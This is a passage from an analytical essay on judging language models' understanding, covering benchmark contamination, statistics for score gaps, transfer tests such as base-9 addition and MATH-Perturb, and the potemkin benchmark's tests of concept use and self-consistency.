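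Some models did markedly worse on it. Yi-6B-Chat's score fell from 43.7 to 35.7 per cent, and the scores of several models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped too. The scores of the strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues used these drops to check the probability method. The scores of models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-trained version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The researchers suspect that some of the inflation came from less direct sources, such as training on similar problems or choosing the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

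In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Gemma2-9B scored 87 per cent on the originals and averaged 79 on the variants, while GPT-4o scored 95 on both. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

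Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign of possible contamination and, more boldly, of a lack of genuine reasoning. The statistics are weaker than these claims require, because their test treated the original score as exact although it came from only 100 questions. At 87 per cent, such a score can vary by almost 7 points either way by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer. They also added irrelevant remarks to the problems, for example that some of the kiwis someone picked were small, and this lowered scores much further. OpenAI's o1-preview fell to 77 per cent. That result is more about distraction than memory, and the models tested are now two years old.

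### Splitting a gap

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, shows how to interpret a drop. It solved 56.6 per cent of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 50.4 per cent of GSM1k's 1,205, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding. We can write

gap = contamination + difference in difficulty + chance.

The more questions a test has, the less chance affects a model's score. If a model solves a proportion p of n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 1.36 points for GSM8K and 1.44 for GSM1k, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.36² + 1.44²) = 1.98 points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or 3.9 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 2.4 and 10.2 points. If there were no true gap, chance would produce a measured gap this large about once in 650 comparisons.

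To measure the difference in difficulty, we need a test-taker that has seen neither test. The results from the people who worked against the clock suggest that the new problems were no harder, but only 14 people took part. A model of about the same ability as Phi-2, with training data known to exclude both tests, would be a better guide. It would serve the same purpose as Koretz's other districts. Suppose this model scored 55 per cent on the old test and 54 on the new one. We would then attribute one point of Phi-2's gap to difficulty and the other 5.3 to contamination.

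The correction adds uncertainty because the reference model's one-point gap has its own margin of error of about 3.9 points. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the margin on the 5.3 points grows to √(3.9² + 3.9²), or 5.5, which is just enough to make zero contamination possible again. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the margin, and more reference models would reduce it further. Many published comparisons omit such calculations. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

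### Gains that stay inside the test

A parallel test such as GSM1k may miss the kind of score inflation that Koretz found, where pupils do well on any question written to the same plan. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for this in models. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves of 125 puzzles each, and trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of one half. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88. On a separate set of detective puzzles, its accuracy stayed at about 28 per cent.

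The comparison isn't perfect, because 28 per cent is close to chance on the detective puzzles, and a modest improvement may not show in the score of a model that is nearly guessing. In a more realistic trial, the researchers mixed four reworded versions of each practised puzzle into a training set of 10,000 examples, a rate based on the duplicates they had found for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised puzzles than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the clean version got worse.

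Practice on one benchmark sometimes improves performance on another. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 per cent. Evaluators therefore have to check whether each gain is real, using a second benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form and on which the model scores well above chance.

### Current programming benchmarks

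The strongest models have little room left to improve on school arithmetic, and the debate has moved to programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each requiring a model to fix a real fault in open-source software, and it was for a time the standard measure of progress. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on it. The company had used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when the prompt gave little more than the task's identification number.

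The tasks had faults too. Engineers reviewed 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious defects in 59.4 per cent. In one, the automatic tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that had seen the answer might pass such a task where a good programmer would fail, so faulty tasks increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the replacement's tasks are broken.

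*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers an audit of coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. The audit uses MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the modified ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0. Most drops on GSM1k were smaller. But changing the requirements can make a task harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to familiarity with the original tasks.

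### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Writing them, and outsiders can't check them | The questions leak, or developers train on the same type |
| Questions newer than the training data | Someone has to keep writing more | Batches differ in difficulty, and a "new" question may resemble an old one |
| Generated variants | Building and checking the templates | The model learns the template |

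GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final test. Zhang and colleagues kept it private, but testing a company's model meant sending the questions to that company, so they kept a few extra questions in reserve in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the test once models had mastered it or by June 2025, whichever came first. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard and a private test, with only a few sample questions published. Its developers acknowledge that keeping the test private makes results harder to reproduce. Secrecy also hides bad questions. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the tasks.

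Questions dated later than a model's training data avoid some of this, because anyone can read them once the models have answered. But each new model has more recent training data, so the questions soon go out of date, and a model that can search the web may find the answers anyway. Unsolved problems go furthest, because they have no answers to leak. Contamination can't be undone, so a benchmark's owners can only replace the questions that have leaked.

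Generated variants are much cheaper to produce than handwritten problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from 100 templates. However, all 50 versions of a problem need the same steps, so they detect a model that has memorised the answer but not one that has memorised the method. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in defending handwritten problems, which cover far more of the subject.

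*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of including audit questions in a high-stakes school test, so that the same pupils answer both kinds of question on the same day and with the same motivation. The audit questions often worked as expected. Benchmark owners could similarly mix a few new questions into each round and compare scores on the old and new questions.

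### Seen is not the same as recalled

A model that has trained on a question may still be able to solve it without recalling the answer. Phi-2 solved half the problems in GSM1k, which had not been published. Zhang and colleagues also note that Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of an inflated score. Its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so it had probably seen the same questions as the others and was strong enough not to need them. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, yet scored almost as well on GSM1k.

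Some scores penalise exposure by marking every leaked question wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each base model's results over 20 benchmarks this way. ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. On HumanEval alone it fell from 100 to 3.7 per cent. The 3.7 per cent would be ERNIE's real ability only if it could have solved none of the leaked problems without seeing them first, which is hardly plausible. The recalculated score is therefore a lower bound on ability. It shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

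A model shows that it is recalling an answer when its response fits the old question better than the one it was given. Schaeffer and Räuker found an example in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. Kimi K3.1 sometimes wrote out marking rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers changed a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of the work with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an automatic judge flagged hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

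When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the model gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task description didn't include any. A well-read musician might have guessed similar ranges. The contradicted rule is stronger evidence, because a model working only from the instructions would have done something different. A correct answer to the original task would not have shown whether the model had seen it before.

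## Can a model use what it has learned on an unfamiliar problem?

A student or model can still answer a new question, such as a GSM-Symbolic variant, by repeating a memorised method. To find out whether students understand a method, an examiner can set a problem where they have to adapt it, or one where nothing suggests that it applies. Both test what Mayer calls transfer. In near transfer, the student uses the method in a setting much like the one where they learned it, and in far transfer, the setting is very different.

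### How well people transfer what they learn

The psychologist Max Wertheimer gave a classic example in *Productive Thinking* (1945). A class had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by dropping perpendiculars from its upper corners to the base line, which gives a rectangle of the same area. Wertheimer then drew a parallelogram standing on its short side. Some pupils protested that they hadn't been taught that yet, and others drew the usual lines and got confused. A few turned the paper round and solved it.

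The pupils who turned the paper understood the purpose of the lines. Suppose a parallelogram rests on its short side, which is 2 centimetres long, and its upper left corner is 3 centimetres above the lower left one and 4 centimetres to its right. A perpendicular from the upper left corner then misses the base. If we turn the figure onto its long side, which measures 5 centimetres, it is only 1.2 centimetres high and the usual drawing works again. The area is 6 square centimetres either way.

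Wertheimer told classroom stories without counting successes. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak counted how many participants solved a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do that would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to send many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large army but not under a small group, so he split his army into small groups that converged on the fortress from all sides.

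About 10 per cent of people solve Duncker's puzzle without the story. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, roughly 30 per cent solved it after reading the story, and about 75 per cent did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. So about 45 readers in 100 could use the story but didn't until they got the hint.

We can also use these figures to judge how much evidence a single result provides. Of the readers who could use the story, 40 per cent (30 out of 75) solved the puzzle unprompted, compared with 10 per cent of people who had never read it. Success is therefore four times as likely in the first group, but failure is only one and a half times as likely in the second (90 per cent against 60). By this standard, a model's failure to transfer an idea is only weak evidence that it doesn't understand the idea. An examiner can learn more by giving a hint and asking again.

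### What makes a problem far

Psychologists argued for a century about how often people achieve far transfer, partly because they meant different things by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to define it in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002). They treat what a person transfers separately from the context of the transfer, which they describe along six dimensions. The examples in the table are new, and its last column lists what each dimension could mean for a language model.

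| Dimension | Near | Far | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | One physics topic to another | Physics to economics | Applies, but the model has trained on both |
| Physical context | The same classroom | School to a boat | No clear equivalent |
| Time | The same lesson | Years later | No clear equivalent, since a finished model doesn't forget between tests |
| Purpose | Two school exercises | A school exercise to a tax return | An exam question to a user's request |
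| Social setting | Working alone both times | Working alone to working in a team | One model to a group of models |
| Modality | Two written problems | A lecture to a piece of carpentry | Text to pictures or actions |

Barnett and Ceci also distinguish between carrying out a procedure when told to and having to think of it first. The hint about the general removes the need to think of the procedure. Many tests of language models remove it too, because the prompt states the rule the model should use.

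How far a problem is from what someone has learned also depends on the person. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies drawn on grids, includes a puzzle based on Kepler's second law, under which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Someone who knows the law may recognise it, while others have to notice that a purple region keeps the same area. The paper warns that people's scores on such puzzles depend partly on their familiarity with the underlying ideas.

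### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models could do and changed the rules but not the reasoning they required. They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an answer y under a set of conditions w. An ordinary test changes x, for example by asking for a different sum, but they changed w.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10 a column carries over when it reaches ten, and in base 9 it carries over when it reaches nine. To add 36 and 47 in base 9, we add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, where base 10 gives 83. Anyone who understands why we carry needs only to replace ten with nine.

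OpenAI's GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23.4 per cent right in base 9. To check whether it had overlooked the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that comes after a given number in base 9, and it got 90 per cent of these right. Most other tasks showed a similar pattern. The programming language Python counts the items in a list from 0. When the researchers told GPT-4 to count from 1, its accuracy at working out what programs would do fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent when the premises contradicted common sense.

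Hints and examples helped. GPT-4 got 38.6 per cent of the base-9 sums right when told to think step by step, and 88.4 per cent when also given 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained, since the model scored 99.9 per cent in base 10 with the same help. But there are more than 5,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples can't have supplied the answers. The model could evidently use what it had learned about addition under the new rule, though not reliably. It needed a good deal of prompting to do so, and Gick and Holyoak's readers had needed prompting too.

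The new rules may also have made the tasks harder. Base-9 sums tend to have more digits than base-10 sums, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would be slower and make mistakes under unfamiliar rules but would manage with enough time. They didn't test this. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its scores are out of date, but the test design is still useful.

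### Changing the method

Base-9 addition uses the familiar method with one number changed. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by altering problems so that the familiar method no longer worked. They chose 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as they could. The simple version has a new answer but needs the same method, and the hard version needs a different method.

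| Model | Original (%) | Simple change (%) | Hard change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The three strongest models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so they weren't relying on stored answers. This was an improvement on a year earlier, when Srivastava and colleagues tested other models on MATH problems with simple changes and found that scores fell by 58 to 80 per cent of their original value.

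All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. With 279 problems, chance can move a score of 78 per cent by about 5 points either way, so drops of 13 points or more are too large for chance to explain. But a good student would lose marks on the hard versions too, so the wrong answers are more informative than the scores.

In one original problem, three of the ten people sitting round a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three who sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the person in the middle must speak second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be in the middle,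 and their two neighbours can speak in either order, which gives 20 successful choices and a probability of 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly, said that all three people must therefore sit together, and answered 1/12. It made ten mistakes in 20 attempts, and three were of this kind. Huang and colleagues call this a form of memorisation, in which a model applies a technique without checking that it still fits. After inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that it caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and they imply that most of the errors had ordinary causes, such as slips in algebra.

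People also hold on to methods that have stopped working. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, filling the large jar and then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice leaves 100. After several problems of this type, Luchins set one with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The practised method gives 42, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 gives 25. Many people who had practised the long method failed to see this. A child could do the subtraction, so they had the knowledge they needed. o1-mini may also have had the knowledge it needed for one of the problems it got wrong, since it solved that problem in 15 of 20 further attempts.

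A hint can also mislead. Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem and its solution before asking them the hard version. For the large commercial models, this fixed 24 to 40 per cent of their errors but also caused new errors on problems they had solved without it. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and most models gained less than 5 points. Gick and Holyoak's hint worked because the general's plan applied to the tumour problem.

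### Removing the right answer

A test-taker can get a multiple-choice question right by recognising the answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, and the final test had 68 questions. The researchers argued that models that reason through the cases should score the same on the changed questions, since the medicine is the same.

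All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, fell from 63 correct answers to 57. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues took the drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

However, the new questions are more demanding, because a student who chooses "None of the other answers" has to be sure that every other option is wrong, rather than just find the best one. Suppose a question asks what a doctor should do about a baby's harmless rash, and the answer is "Reassure the parents". If "None of the other answers" replaces that option, a student might well choose a mild cream. The final test left out nearly a third of the original 100 questions, which suggests that the change can easily spoil a question. No people took the test, so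 we don't know how many marks a medical student would lose.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) also reports a large drop in accuracy, from about 63.2 to 28.5 per cent, when "None of the above" replaced the correct answers. Further training raised it to 57.7 per cent. A model that recovers this much through practice on the format probably already had much of the relevant knowledge but was failing to reject the other options.

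A model can also acquire the opposite habit of favouring "None of the answers is correct". *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, June 2026) tested 21 models on altered exam questions. MediPhi, a small medical model, was the only one whose score rose on the Polish exams, and the researchers traced its gain to a bias towards this option. A model that always chose it would have scored perfectly on Bedi and colleagues' altered test, so a fair version needs some questions where that option is wrong.

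The best model in the Polish study, Qwen3.5-122B, scored about 31 points lower on the altered Polish questions and 28 points lower on the English ones. These figures combine the missing-answer questions with two other kinds of altered question, which require the model to pick out every correct statement or option. Guessing is less likely to succeed on those two kinds, so some of the drop would occur even if the model knew the material equally well in both formats. Lasik and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models.

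### Recall and application in school science

Teachers who follow Bloom's taxonomy would expect students to do better at recalling facts than at applying them. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, checked whether this holds for language models. Their benchmark has 1,078 questions for middle school and 1,150 for high school, divided into recall, conceptual and applied questions. They tested nine models that schools can download and run themselves. The table gives five models' first-try scores on the high-school questions.

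| Model | Recall (%) | Conceptual (%) | Applied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS 120b | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 91 | 93 | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8b | 87 | 80 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 83 | 75 | 75 |

The two weakest models show the expected gap of 8 to 10 points between recall and application, but the stronger models show almost none. The stronger models may be able to apply school science as well as they can recall it, or the applied questions may not require much transfer.

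The way the researchers made the benchmark somewhat supports the second explanation. Another language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 Thinking, wrote all the questions. It was trained on many of the same kinds of material as the models being tested, so the situations it invents are likely to be familiar to them. If so, the questions don't test application in Bloom and colleagues' sense. Three more models then checked the questions, and the researchers dropped any that the three disagreed on. This removes faulty questions, but also some hard ones that a model might have got wrong. One of the three, OSS 120b, later came first in the test.

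On many questions, at least 95 per cent of the models' answers were right. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether their benchmark is too easy or school science no longer challenges these models. A former science teacher reviewed 240 of the questions and found that they didn't fully match the official standards. A test of transfer would need applied questions about situations that textbooks don't use.

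### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to memorise. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 500 such problems from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted many readers and votes, and had no replies at all. Language models then screened out questions that were vague or looked easy, and people reviewed the rest.

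The questions had no answer key. The researchers found that models are better at spotting wrong answers to hard questions than at producing right ones, so they had models check each answer several times before passing it to human experts. The best model's answers passed the automatic check on 75 questions (15 per cent). Some of these answers turned out to be correct, but passing the check doesn't guarantee that an answer is right.

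Nie and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have solved a question elsewhere. Even a question that nobody has answered can require little transfer. Some of the science fiction questions ask for the title of a book from a half-remembered plot, so a model could succeed by having read the book or by searching for it. Other questions may need only a routine calculation that no expert has bothered to do. Each question needs a separate judgement about what solving it would involve.

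Researchers had worked for decades on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once. Each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, or about a trillion for 40 variables. The best known methods were faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew like c^n for some fixed c greater than 1. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, as many other results assumed, no method could avoid such growth.

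Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives a method for solving 3-SAT in which the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than n. For every c above 1, the method therefore takes less than c^n time on large enough problems, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

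The model can't have recalled this answer, because nobody had published one and most of the relevant literature assumed that none existed. It may have recalled many of the techniques, as any mathematician would, but it had to find out which of them would work together. By the examiner's definition this is strong evidence of understanding, far stronger than a high mark on a school test. But it is a single success, and we heard about the problem because the model solved it. We can't turn it into a score without knowing how many other open problems the model tried. We would have learned almost nothing from a failure, since every human expert had failed too.

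### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A person who can do research in computer science can also count coffee mugs, but this is less certain for a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

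The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

Part of this fall would occur even if the model's mistakes were random. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89 per cent of the time. The consistency score makes a small error rate easier to see, though the single-try score already reflects some of the same weakness. Consistency is also closer to what we mean by understanding, since we would doubt that a child understood counting if she could count mugs on Monday but not on Tuesday.

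The questions aren't a fair sample of easy tasks either. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and that reviewers agreed would make a failure look absurd. A random set of easy questions would presumably produce higher scores. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that misreads the colour of a letter may still understand colours and letters.

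These errors still suggest that Dennett's quick-probe assumption is less reliable for models than for people. If a person wrote a proof about 3-SAT, we could safely infer that they can follow simple instructions every time. Anthropic's internal model may well be able to do this too, but an examiner would have to test it separately.

### Distance from unknown training data

Gick and Holyoak had just given their participants the story about the general, so they knew how far the participants had to transfer the idea. Someone who tests a language model usually doesn't know what it has learned or from where. Wu and colleagues say nobody can be certain how rare their altered rules were in the training data.

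Their results suggest that a rule's rarity matters more than how much it differs from the usual one. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 or base 16 is, yet GPT-4, answering without step-by-step reasoning, got only 23.4 per cent of the sums right in base 9, compared with 82.3 per cent in base 8 and 63 per cent in base 16. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so those bases appear much more often in text. GPT-4 also did better at placing chords on a guitar with its lowest string tuned down from E to D, a common tuning in rock music, than on guitars with rarer tunings.

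Huang and colleagues could measure how close each altered problem was to its original, and a search by meaning nearly always ranked the original first. But this measures the distance to only one known problem. A textbook may contain the puzzle about the three presenters in almost the same form, and a model trained on that textbook would not need transfer to solve it.

Publishing the training data would help only partly. A search program can find texts with similar words or topics, but the general's army and the doctor's rays share neither. To find every text that might have taught a model to split up a force and have it converge, the program would have to recognise the same idea in any setting, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

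An examiner can invent a rule, teach it to the model in the prompt and then set problems that use it. The examiner then knows what the lesson contained, much as Gick and Holyoak did. The model may still have trained on a similar rule, though, and the examiner could easily miss the resemblance.

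## What does a good explanation in the model's own words show?

An examiner can't easily set a language model an unfamiliar problem when nobody knows what it was trained on. Asking the model to explain something in its own words looks easier, because only the wording has to be new. Teachers use this method because pupils struggle to reword something they have only memorised. A pupil has to know what Newton's third law is about to restate it without the words "action" and "reaction".

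### Explaining and learning

Explaining also helps people learn. In a 1994 experiment, Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain to themselves each line of a class text on blood circulation as they read it. Ten other pupils read the text twice without explaining it. The pupils who explained gained 32 per cent between a test before the reading and one after it, while the others gained 22 per cent. Those who explained most also understood the most afterwards.

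With only 24 pupils, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but there is a plausible reason for it. Textbooks leave out steps, and pupils who explain a line to themselves have to supply them. A good explanation therefore often contains something the pupil worked out.

Once trained, a language model doesn't learn this way, because explaining something doesn't change its weights. But writing out the steps can improve its current answer, as it did when GPT-4 added numbers in base 9.

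The bigger difference is that a model can reword an idea with almost no effort. It has trained on many wordings of the same ideas, so it can explain Newton's third law to a ten-year-old or turn it into a sea shanty. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a philosophical paper, notes that people have long taken fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, and that language models now routinely produce fluent explanations.

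A good explanation is weak evidence that a model understands an idea if models explain ideas almost as well when they can't use them as when they can. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80 per cent of pupils who understand an idea can explain it well, and so can 20 per cent of those who don't. If half the class understands the idea, a good explanation raises the chance that a particular pupil does from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that models explain an idea well 98 per cent of the time when they can use it and 90 per cent of the time when they can't. A good explanation then raises the chance that a model can use the idea from 50 to only 52 per cent, even though the explanation may be better than any pupil's.

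### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues built the potemkin benchmark to find out how often models can explain a concept but not use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have spent on it. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent correct.

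After defining a concept correctly, a model had to use it in three kinds of task. In the classification task, it decided whether an example fitted the concept. Each literary or game-theory concept came with five true examples and five false ones. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists.

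In the generation task, the model wrote its own example of the concept and had to meet some extra conditions. It might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

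Mancoridis and colleagues report overall failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but these figures are not all on the same scale. A model that guesses whether an example fits will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 equivalent to guessing. The 0.55 means that 27.5 per cent of the classification answers were wrong. According to the note to the published results, only the classification values were scaled, so the other two rates each mean that 40 per cent were wrong. The table gives all the results as percentages of wrong answers.

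| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

These error rates are high for models that had just defined the concept correctly, but not all of them measure a failure to understand it. When generating examples, the models did worst in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. A model there might have to invent a game that gives a player particular payoffs and never repeats a number. It could know what a zero-sum game is and still repeat a number. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so its generation score has a standard error of about 9 points.

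Classification has a different weakness, because the right answer is sometimes open to dispute. DeepSeek-R1 got 9 per cent of the game-theory examples wrong, but 41 per cent of the posts about psychological biases. Whether a game is zero-sum can be settled mathematically, but psychologists can disagree about whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people are selfish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority of the psychologists on 31 per cent of the posts, yet made no mistakes when it generated examples of biases or edited posts to add or remove them. Some of its answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable readings of borderline posts.

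The benchmark also can't show how much a good definition is worth as evidence. We would have to compare models that defined a concept correctly with models that didn't, but only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong.

### Models that mark their own work

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models have a consistent idea of the concepts they misuse. They asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own answers in a separate query and asked whether they fitted the concept.

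Once we undo the same doubling, the models' answers contradicted each other 11 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o, and on game theory it was 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no better than chance. The three models that write out their reasoning before they answer were much more consistent, with rates of 8 per cent for o1-mini, 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always applies a false rule that a haiku must never mention a colour.

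The researchers also devised a test that needs no human marking. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It then marks each answer in a separate query. Because some models might accept every answer, the model also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error and marks that too. Rejecting the original answer or accepting the altered one counts as a disagreement. The published rate of 0.62 is again double the actual rate of disagreement, which was about 31 per cent.

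Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and either mistake would show a misunderstanding. The test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate can only be higher.

An example from the paper shows how this works. Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, which is right, because brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. But when Claude marked the answer, it didn't agree with it. Someone who understood cousins wouldn't have made that mistake.

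The argument is less convincing when a disagreement has a more ordinary cause. Under the marking instructions, the model could accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct. A strict marker might reject a sound answer because of one imprecise sentence, and an arithmetic slip doesn't show that anyone has misunderstood a concept. The argument also doesn't account for the altered answers. If the model tries to add an error but the new version is still correct, the model will be right to accept it, but the test will count this as a potemkin even though there was no misunderstanding.

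The 31 per cent therefore measures disagreement and isn't a guaranteed minimum for misunderstanding. The 0.62 is even less suitable as a minimum, because it isn't a share of the questions.

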